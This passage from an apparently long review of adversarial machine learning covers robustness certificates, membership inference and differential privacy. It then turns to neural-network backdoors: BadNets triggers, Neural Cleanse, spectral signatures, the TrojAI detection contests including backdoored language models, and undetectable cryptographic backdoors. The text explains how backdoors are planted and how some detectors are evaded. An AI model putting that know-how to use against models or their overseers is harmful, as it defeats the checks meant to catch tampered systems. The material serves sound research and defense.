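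Papers on robustness seldom show how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with undefended ones. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the robust models' accuracy on ordinary pictures was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of undefended networks of the same design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The CIFAR figures are rougher because Bunzel had to compare many of those models with a related design.

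### Proving that an answer cannot change

An adversarially trained model may withstand many attacks and still fail against the next one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wanted to escape what they called a "cat-and-mouse game". Earlier researchers had proved robustness for small networks, but their methods could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing could handle them because it makes no assumptions about the network's design.

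The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels each one with an ordinary classifier f, and returns the most common label. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the picture changes slightly, the old and new distributions of noisy copies mostly overlap, so the share of copies that get each label can't change much.

To see how much it can change, suppose that f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies, and the runner-up, B, to a share p_B. An attacker then changes the picture by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse.

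Nothing is known about f except its votes, so the proof has to assume the least favorable classifier that fits them. Using an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters. At the start, the boundary of A's region lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the picture. The move brings the picture closer to it by ‖δ‖, so A's new share is at least

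Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the same reasoning, B's share can grow to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

A is certain to keep its lead as long as the first quantity is larger than the second. Φ always increases, so this is the same as requiring

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

Solving for ‖δ‖ shows that the answer cannot change while ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "dog" and 1% "wolf". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If the attacker moves the picture by 1.0, "dog" still gets at least 63% of the votes and "wolf" at most 37%. At 1.16 the two could tie. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because some classifier with the same shares would change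 its answer just beyond R.

The method was tested on 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the smoothed model labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the picture within the given radius would alter the label.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
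| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures are from 2019, and later methods have certified more. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. That is a small allowance for an attacker who can change the whole picture. ImageNet tests of adversarial training usually allow each color value to change by up to 4/255. Changing every color value in a 224-by-224 picture by that much moves the picture a distance of about 6.1, which is more than any radius in the table. The certificates also don't cover rotations, crops or stickers larger than the radius allows.

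The guarantee is also probabilistic, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on one graphics card and left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Labeling a picture without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The model gives no label when the vote among the copies is too close, and an attacker can sometimes cause this without breaking the guarantee.

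Networks with proofs for the per-pixel limit have lost even more accuracy on ordinary photographs. RobustBench lists one small network from 2020 that is proven to withstand every 8/255 attack on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, almost the same as the proven figure. But it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary photographs correctly, less than half the score of an undefended network.

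### Would a real attacker make only small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but didn't find a compelling example (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). Their coauthor Goodfellow had helped start this line of research.

The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is a stop sign that someone alters to fool a self-driving car. A subtle alteration takes skill to calculate and may fail in different light or from a different angle. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

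Other attackers have more freedom than the standard test allows. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so the images don't have to resemble an original. Even when an attacker wants to go unnoticed, the usual distance measures are a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it changes most of the pixel values and can count as a large alteration.

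Researchers who defend studying the small-change problem reply that the field has to start somewhere. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to a well-defined class of attacks "an important stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. Goodfellow compared the problem to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient. Gilmer and colleagues accepted the work as basic science but objected to papers that presented it as security.

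The stepping-stone argument would be stronger if resistance to small changes carried over to other kinds of change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a counterexample in *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's documentation. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage. Small changes therefore seem useful as a minimum test, as Carlini and colleagues argued, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an attacker who makes other kinds of change.

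### Use outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that companies protect image models in either of these ways. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had analyzed the threats to a real system and then used the standard small-change rules to secure it. Six years later, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues judged in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that defense development had stalled and that the field seemed no closer to securing applications "beyond additional training". Companies don't have to disclose how they train their models, so some may use adversarial training without announcing it.

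The loss of ordinary accuracy would explain much of the reluctance. If Goodfellow's break-even calculation is repeated for the best robust CIFAR-10 model, that model is a better choice than RobustBench's undefended network once attackers supply about 1.5% of the inputs. But a company that can choose any model should compare it with the best undefended models, which get 99.5% of ordinary photographs right. If those models also fail on every attacked photograph, the threshold is about 7.3%, close to the figure Goodfellow found for ImageNet in 2018.

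Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have wrongly focused on defending the model, which is usually one part of a larger system with passwords, logs and people who respond to alarms. A widely used IBM software library contains 31 defenses against altered inputs, and all of them either filter the inputs or change the model. Like Carlini, they think reviewers ask too much, since they expect a defense to be almost perfect against an attacker who has already got past the system's other protections.

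They illustrate this with a 2023 paper on hospital software that flags staff who open patient records without good reason. In the attack, a nurse or doctor makes extra record requests so that the improper one looks normal. The attack assumes white-box access to the detection model, which hospital staff are unlikely to have. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes the attacker knows of about 24,700 of the roughly 82,500 requests made in a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Someone in the IT department might know of them all, but could probably bypass the software.

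Black-box attackers also have to send a model many unusual queries before they succeed, and Eykholt and colleagues found that simple monitoring could stop existing attacks at that stage. But most of the attacks they tested weren't designed to hide their queries, so this was not an adaptive test. Monitoring also can't help when attackers download the model or use an altered image they developed on a model of their own. Defending the whole system makes most sense for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where it can limit queries and close accounts. A robust model is still useful there, because it may force attackers to send more queries, which makes them easier to notice.

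### What the defenses owe to published attacks

Adversarial training requires an attack, because the attack produces the training data. The mathematics of preparing for the worst case is much older, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Attack papers showed that image classifiers can fail badly on images very close to ordinary ones, and provided a fast way to find those images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks, and Mądry's group later got much better results with the iterated attack that Kurakin and others had published.

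A company that had discovered these attacks and kept them secret could have trained its own models in the same way, but it would have had much less reason to trust the result. Mądry's group released its code and invited outsiders to break the networks. The defense is credible because skilled people have spent years trying, and that evidence would not exist if attackers didn't publish.

Certified robustness depends less on any particular attack than adversarial training does. Randomized smoothing trains its classifier on inputs with random noise added, and its proof uses no adversarial examples. An earlier version of the guarantee used inequalities from differential privacy. Attack papers did motivate the search for proofs by repeatedly breaking defenses that had none. They had also defined the problem in terms of small, measurable changes to an input. That definition made a proof possible,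 but it limited the proof to a kind of attack that Gilmer and colleagues found no examples of attackers needing to use.

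## Membership inference and differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best candidate for a durable defense that came out of published attacks. Like certified robustness, it comes with a proof, but this proof covers every way of analyzing what the defender releases, including methods not yet invented. It began as a response to attacks on published statistics, more than a decade before researchers tried membership inference on machine learning services.

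### Reconstructing a database from its statistics

Hospitals, employers and census offices often publish totals instead of individual records, but totals can still reveal private facts about one person. If a company reports that 62 of its employees have a certain illness, and that 61 of those who joined before last Monday have it, anyone who knows the one person who started on Monday has learned a diagnosis. An obvious remedy is to make every answer slightly wrong, and in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the answers have to be.

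*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Aloni Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a simple model. A database covers n people, each with a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they have the illness. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people in a group have a secret of 1. The database's owner answers with an error of at most αn. After asking about every possible group, the attacker writes down any list of n secrets that fits all the answers to within αn.

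That list is wrong for at most 4αn people. Those people fall into two groups, the 1s listed as 0s and the 0s listed as 1s. The attacker asked about every group of people, including these two. For each of the two, the true count and the count on the attacker's list differ by the size of the group. Both counts are within αn of the owner's answer, so they differ by at most 2αn, and each group therefore has at most 2αn people. Even if the owner's answers are off by as much as 5% of the database's size, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

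With 100 people there are more than 10³⁰ groups to ask about, so nobody could carry out this attack. In Dinur and Nissim's faster version, the attacker asks about a number of random groups proportional to n, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find a list that fits the answers. It works if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* holds that this discovery "directly led to the definition of differential privacy", and the authorship supports that, since Nissim worked on both the attack and the definition. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, opens by presenting its work as a continuation of research that Dinur and Nissim began. This link between attack and defense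 is more direct than any in the history of image classifiers. The definition might have arrived anyway, since Alexandre Evfimievski and colleagues had published the same condition in 2003 for data that people randomize before handing it over. They too were responding to a weakness, because an earlier measure of privacy was based only on averages and so allowed rare but serious breaches.

### A limit on what one record can change

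Suppose M is a procedure that takes in a database and releases something with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here ε limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The 2006 definition has no δ, which is equivalent to setting it to 0.

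For a simple count, the owner can meet the definition by adding random noise y whose probability is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). One person changes the true count by at most 1, so the noise needed to produce any given output also changes by at most 1, and the probability of that output changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 the noise has an average size of 1, whether the count is 50 or 50 million. If one person could change a statistic by up to 10, the noise would have to be ten times as large.

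The definition doesn't stop people from learning facts about the world. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, who the attacker knows is a smoker. A differentially private study may show that smoking is linked to lung disease, and the attacker will then conclude that Alice is at high risk. But the attacker would conclude the same if Alice had stayed out of the study.

Privacy losses add up, so two releases with ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of ε = 2. A data owner who keeps answering queries therefore has to limit the total. Later analysis of a release can't weaken its guarantee. This means a published attack can't defeat a correctly implemented guarantee, but it can expose a faulty implementation or an ε too large to offer much protection.

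The limit on membership inference follows directly. An attack treats some outputs as signs that a person's record was in the data, and S can be the set of those outputs. The probability of S when the record was there is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it identifies. The probability of S when the record was missing is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags. So

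TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

If ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. The attacker can expect to identify at most 273 of every 100,000 members, while wrongly flagging 100 of every 100,000 non-members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the right-hand side is nearly 3. Since no rate can exceed 1, the formula places no limit on the attacker at this false-positive rate.

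### Finding one person in pooled DNA

Two years after Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy, geneticists published a membership attack on real research data, and the organizations holding the data responded by restricting access. Studies that look for genetic causes of disease compare hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. For many of these studies, researchers had published how common each variant was among the participants, believing that pooling the data hid individuals.

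Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, were mainly interested in forensics, where investigators want to know whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that many people have touched. At each position j they calculated

D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|.

Y_j is the person's own frequency for a variant, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies of most of their genome. Pop_j is the variant's frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M_j is its frequency in the mixture. If Y_j is 1, Pop_j is 0.30 and M_j is 0.31, then D_j is 0.70 − 0.69, or 0.01. That difference is almost no evidence by itself. But if the person is in the mixture, the differences tend to be positive across the genome, and their average becomes large relative to its standard error. Small effects add up here much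 as small pixel changes do in an adversarial example.

Homer and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made from the DNA of more than 40 people, and diluted some of the mixtures with DNA from 184 others. They identified every member with no false positives. Using 50,000 positions worked as well as all 500,000. In simulations, the method could detect someone who made up only a thousandth of the mixture. Published frequencies would work in place of a physical sample, so someone with a participant's genetic profile could learn that the participant had been in, say, the patient group of a study on a stigmatized disease.

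The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed such data from its public databases on August 25, 2008, four days before the paper's publication date. Researchers could still apply for access if they agreed to keep the data confidential. In its fact sheet, NIH (2008) said that the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute had withdrawn similar data. NIH also said it knew of no one who had used the method against its databases, and that an attacker would first need a detailed genetic profile of the target, which few people outside research could obtain. Reactions to the closure covered the full range of opinion, according to the editors' introduction to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009).

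In November 2018, NIH reversed the policy for most studies but kept controls on summary results from studies of isolated populations or stigmatizing traits. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explained that open summary results were valuable for research and care and carried little risk. Researchers had continued to publish summary results in journals and share them through other public databases throughout the restriction, yet NIH knew of no participant identified from them outside research demonstrations. That is fairly good evidence that the danger was small, though someone who secretly identified a participant would have had no reason to report it. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed stricter rules for individual genomic data but listed genomic summary results among the data that typically should not need controls.

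The attack worked, and NIH restricted access to the data within days. It could act so fast because it controlled the databases. It didn't need a new defense, and the restriction wasn't based on differential privacy. The restriction made research harder for ten years, although the attack had no known victims.

### Shadow models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied membership inference to trained models. They attacked Google and Amazon services that trained models on customers' uploaded data without revealing the models' parameters or type. A model is often more confident about records it was trained on than about new ones. The attacker has to learn to recognize that difference without access to the model's training data.

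The solution was to build "shadow models". The attacker gathers records similar to the target model's training data and uses the same service to train several models on them. Because the attacker chose the training records, they can easily collect each shadow model's outputs on records it was trained on and on records it wasn't. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish these two sets of outputs and applies it to the target model's outputs.

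The attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing, on models that sorted 10,000 shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. Its accuracy on Texas hospital records was above 70%. Shokri and colleagues also tried an attacker with no shopping data, who made up records and kept those that Google's model classified confidently. This attacker found about half of the members, and about 90% of the records it flagged were members.

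Google's shopping model got 99.9% of its training records right but only 65.6% of new ones, a sign that it had largely memorized its data. The attack did no better than chance on a census model that chose between two answers and was almost equally accurate on training records and new ones. Memorization explained only part of the leakage, since one of Amazon's models had a wider accuracy gap than Google's but leaked less.

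Shokri and colleagues tested simple defenses on a model they had trained themselves. Without defenses, the attack could tell with 92% accuracy whether a record was in the model's training data. Rounding the model's probabilities to one decimal place reduced this only to 89%, and releasing only the top label reduced it to 66%. Regularization, which penalizes large parameters to discourage memorizing, did better. A moderate amount lowered the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new shoppers from 66% to 72%. Regularization strong enough to nearly stop the attack lowered the model's accuracy by three points on the shopping data and twenty on the hospital data.

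The paper pointed out that differentially private training would stop this kind of attack by construction, with some loss of accuracy. The defense was already ten years old, but the paper gave model owners a reason to use it and a way to measure how much they needed it.

### Why the false-positive rate matters

For several years, researchers judged membership attacks by their average accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that this was the wrong measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious privacy concern.

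The difference between average accuracy and performance at a low false-positive rate matters most when an attacker screens many people. Suppose 10,000 out of 100,000 candidates were in the training data. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has an average accuracy of 60%. It would flag 6,000 members and 36,000 non-members, so only 14% of its accusations would be correct. An attack that flags 8.4% of members but only 0.1% of non-members would make 840 correct accusations and 90 false ones.

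The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 model and got an average accuracy of 60%. But on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. Some pictures are so easy that a model gets them right whether or not it has seen them. The 1% of pictures with the highest loss, however, were all non-members, so the attack could reliably identify data that had not been used for training, which is little threat to privacy.

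Their likelihood-ratio attack corrects for how easy each record is. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the target record and half without it, and notes the probability p that each gives to the record's correct label. The formula log(p/(1 − p)) turns these probabilities into scores that roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that had the record and another to those that didn't, then gets the target model's score and calculates

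Λ = (height of the "with" curve at that score) / (height of the "without" curve at that score).

Suppose the scores for an unusual picture center on 6 when the picture is in the training set and on 2 when it isn't, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 5, Λ is e⁴, or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy picture, the centers might be 8 and 7.5. A score of 8 then gives a Λ of only 1.13, although the model is more confident about this picture than about the unusual one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which randomized smoothing also relies on, no test identifies more members at a given false-positive rate if the curves are correct and the attacker has only this score.

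The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with up to 256 shadow models for the attacks that need them.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Attack on unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on unusual records has the worst average accuracy of the four, but by the better measure it beats both attacks listed above it. It had been published years earlier. Like the designers of image defenses, privacy researchers had relied on weak tests that made models look safer than they were. At the same false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 but only 1.4% on a small language model.

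A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so 256 of them took about a day. Training that many larger models takes too much compute, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) says the standard test is often impractical for this reason. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) tries to reduce the training needed by comparing how well the target model fits the record in question with how well it fits many other records. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes the likelihood-ratio attack as the state of the art for anyone who can train enough shadow models.

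### Private training and its audits

Engineers usually make a neural network differentially private by changing gradient descent. In ordinary training, each step averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and one example with a huge gradient can noticeably change the parameters. In private training, the engineer first shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a fixed length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1. No example can then change the batch's total by more than C. The engineer adds random noise in proportion to C, takes the step, and repeats the procedure thousands of times, tracking the total ε and δ.

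Clipping and noise make the model less accurate. Martín Abadi and colleagues, who developed the standard version of private training in 2016, reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. In 2022, Soham De and colleagues reached 81.4% with the same ε and no extra data. An ordinary network reaches roughly 95%. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a model may need to memorize rare examples to do well on similar ones, and private training hides the influence of any single example.

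Attacks now serve to check whether private training does what its designers promise. Rearranging the earlier bound gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose a company says that its training code guarantees ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and an auditor's attack finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the auditor has run enough trials to rule out luck, the true ε must be at least ln(49.99), or about 3.9, so the code has a bug or the proof has a mistake. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited the public code of one private training method this way and showed, with near certainty, that it did not provide the privacy its designers had claimed. An audit can't prove that a system is private, because a better attack might always raise the lower limit on ε. But the auditor's lower limit and the designer's upper limit now bracket the true ε. Image researchers could get both kinds of limit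 only for small attacks on certified models.

Informal defenses have done much worse. Diffix, a commercial database system, tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than Dinur and Nissim's result suggests is necessary. It added some noise for every condition in a query, so an attacker who specified a random group by listing its members one at a time got an answer too noisy to use. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reports that some of its own authors still reconstructed data from the system. In 2024 Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Tramèr tested five informal defenses for trained models. They adapted their attacks to each defense and measured leakage for the most vulnerable records instead of the average. They found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage about tenfold. None of the five did as well as private training with so little noise that its formal guarantee was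 meaningless. Clipping and a little noise thus seem to protect people in practice even without a meaningful guarantee.

### The census

Organizations that hold sensitive data have adopted differential privacy far more widely than any defense for image classifiers. The US Census Bureau used a variant in OnTheMap, a public mapping tool, as early as 2008. By 2016, companies were collecting statistics about browsers and common user behavior with a version that randomizes data on people's devices.

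The largest test came with the 2020 census. In 2018 the Census Bureau carried out a reconstruction attack on its own published statistics, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* credits the result with motivating the Bureau's switch to differential privacy. This is close to the ideal case for publishing attacks, because academics described a weakness in theory, and fifteen years later a data owner used their idea to test itself and changed its methods.

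Many users of census data objected. The Bureau kept each state's total population exact but added noise to the counts for smaller areas, which states use to draw voting districts. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the practice and lost. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that the Bureau's attack was less impressive than it looked, because many of the reconstructed records would have matched a real person by chance. Supporters reply that any method must give up some accuracy, since Dinur and Nissim's result applies to every system that answers too many questions too accurately.

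The Bureau also chose weak privacy settings to keep the figures useful. For the redistricting tables on people, it set ε to 17.14. This makes e^ε about 28 million, so the formal bound barely limits what an attacker could learn from all the tables together. The noise may well defeat every reconstruction method tried so far, but that is a claim about known attacks, like the claims designers made for image defenses. Critics can fairly say that the census gave up accuracy for a proof that guarantees little.

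### Language models

Membership is harder to define for a language model. *Position* gives the example of a model that can summarize the plot of Harry Potter. It may have been trained on the novels, or only on Wikipedia articles and reviews that describe them. Training sets also contain many near-copies of the same text, so a passage that is technically a non-member may differ from a member by a few words.

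Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is difficult to find text that a model definitely hasn't seen. Some researchers used text written after the model's training ended. Their attacks looked successful, but Debeshee Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple rules that didn't use the model at all did even better on such tests. For instance, a passage that mentions a recent year probably wasn't in the training data. The attacks may only have been distinguishing old text from new. When Michael Duan and colleagues drew the training text and the unseen text from the same collection, most attacks did barely better than guessing.

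The attacks might still have been too weak to detect what the models leaked. The likelihood-ratio attack would settle this, but it requires training many copies of the model, which *Position* describes as impractical for language models. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran it on models with up to a billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its success remained limited under realistic training conditions. A low average success rate doesn't mean that every passage is safe, and researchers have extracted training data from ChatGPT. But it does make membership tests weak evidence in copyright disputes over what a company trained on.

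Differentially private training avoids the testing problem because its guarantee comes from the training procedure and doesn't depend on finding suitable non-members. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start, with ε = 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. With these values, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.74% of members. Google judged the model about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so a secret that appears in many training documents has much less protection.

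## Backdoors and poisoned training data

Like membership inference, most backdoor attacks exploit a model's dependence on its training data. Researchers have published backdoor attacks on neural networks since 2017 and built many detectors for them. No detector works against every kind of backdoor, but there is still no well-documented case of anyone using a hidden trigger against a deployed model.

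### What the attacker controls and what the victim sees

Training a large network is expensive, so many organizations pay someone else to do it or download a model that is already trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied what a dishonest trainer could do. The customer specifies the network's design and supplies the training data. The trainer controls the training, including which examples to add and how to label them, and returns the finished parameters. The customer then accepts the model if it is accurate enough on pictures the trainer has never seen.

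A network with a backdoor can pass a test on ordinary images. On handwritten digits, one such network misread 0.48% of ordinary images, slightly fewer than the 0.50% misread by a network without a backdoor. But it gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of images with the trigger. In a second experiment, the trigger was a sticker on a US traffic sign. Depending on the sticker, the network's average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network, and it labeled 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labeled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

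The backdoor partly survived when another user adapted the network to Swedish signs using only clean pictures. The new network correctly identified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When the attacker had strengthened the backdoor beforehand, the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%. A company can therefore end up with a backdoor from a supplier it has never dealt with.

The attacker here has far more power than the spammers in earlier poisoning research, who could only add examples. But the attacker has to commit first, and the defender can then take as long as needed to study the delivered model. By Goodfellow's reasoning, this should make defense easier than it is against altered pictures.

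### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. An attacker normally has to change many pixels to make a classifier take any picture at all for a dog. If the classifier has a backdoor for "dog", a small patch is enough. For each label t, the defender searches for the smallest such patch by minimizing the average over some clean pictures x of

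L((1 − m)·x + m·p, t) + λ·(sum of m).

Here p is a pattern, and the mask m sets how much the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. L is the loss when the desired answer is t, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small masks.

The defender then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small. Suppose ten labels need masks of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels. The median is 80, and the median distance from it is 10. A standard correction scales that distance to about 14.8 pixels, which serves as the unit. The smallest mask is 68 pixels below the median, or 4.6 units, which is past the usual cutoff of 2. The defender concludes that this label has a backdoor, and can use the reconstructed patch to train the model to ignore it.

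Neural Cleanse is designed for triggers that are small and always look the same. In 2021 Anh Nguyen and Anh Tran used a slight warping of the whole picture as a trigger, and Neural Cleanse did not detect it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) adds that reconstructing the trigger can also be difficult when several triggers lead to the same label. Models without backdoors cause false alarms too, because some learn shortcuts, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, that the search may flag as backdoors.

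Reconstructing a trigger can also be very slow. For models that locate objects in a scene, scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model in a contest that allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and its partners cut this to a few minutes, with an average detection accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for older methods. Some of this improvement came from searching only for polygon-shaped patches, so their scanner relied on an even narrower assumption about the trigger.

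### Traces in the training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In 2018 Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry found that these examples often leave a statistical trace inside the network, which they called a spectral signature. To look for it, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each example, which is a list of numbers. For most pictures labeled "dog", these numbers reflect the features of dogs, but for the poisoned ones they mostly reflect the trigger.

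The defender subtracts the average representation r̄, finds the direction v along which the pictures with this label differ most, and gives each picture the score

((r − r̄)·v)².

If the poisoned pictures cause most of the variation along v, they get the highest scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures and trains a new network on the rest.

The method fails if the poisoned examples don't stand out. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues designed poisoned data whose representations blended in with those of clean data, and defeated several detectors of this kind. The method also doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model without its training data.

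### The TrojAI competitions

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, focused on finished models for that reason. It announced its TrojAI program in 2019 and paid several teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created models with and without backdoors, gave the teams labeled examples, and tested their detectors on models the teams hadn't seen. One set of examples had 288 street sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors.

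Some detectors learned to recognize statistical oddities in a model's parameters. Others used trigger reconstruction, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. The table shows the best AUC achieved by a reconstruction method in some of the rounds. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

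| Round | Task of the models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Locating objects in images | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Recognizing hackers' network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 1.00 |

These scores are high, but the teams knew roughly what to expect. A detector that learns from example models relies on the suspect model resembling them. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the type of trigger. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

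The perfect score for language models depended partly on NIST's choice to test only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst detector did about as well as guessing. This was a small test, and in an earlier question-answering round weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can try the trigger many times doesn't need it to work 95% of the time.

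### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a better detector would still miss some backdoors, provided that certain standard assumptions of cryptography are true. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it take any application, change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and get the loan approved.

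Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Roughly, the altered model checks whether some minor details of the application form a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if they do. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the change. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't produce a new one. But this guarantee doesn't cover a customer who can inspect the parameters.

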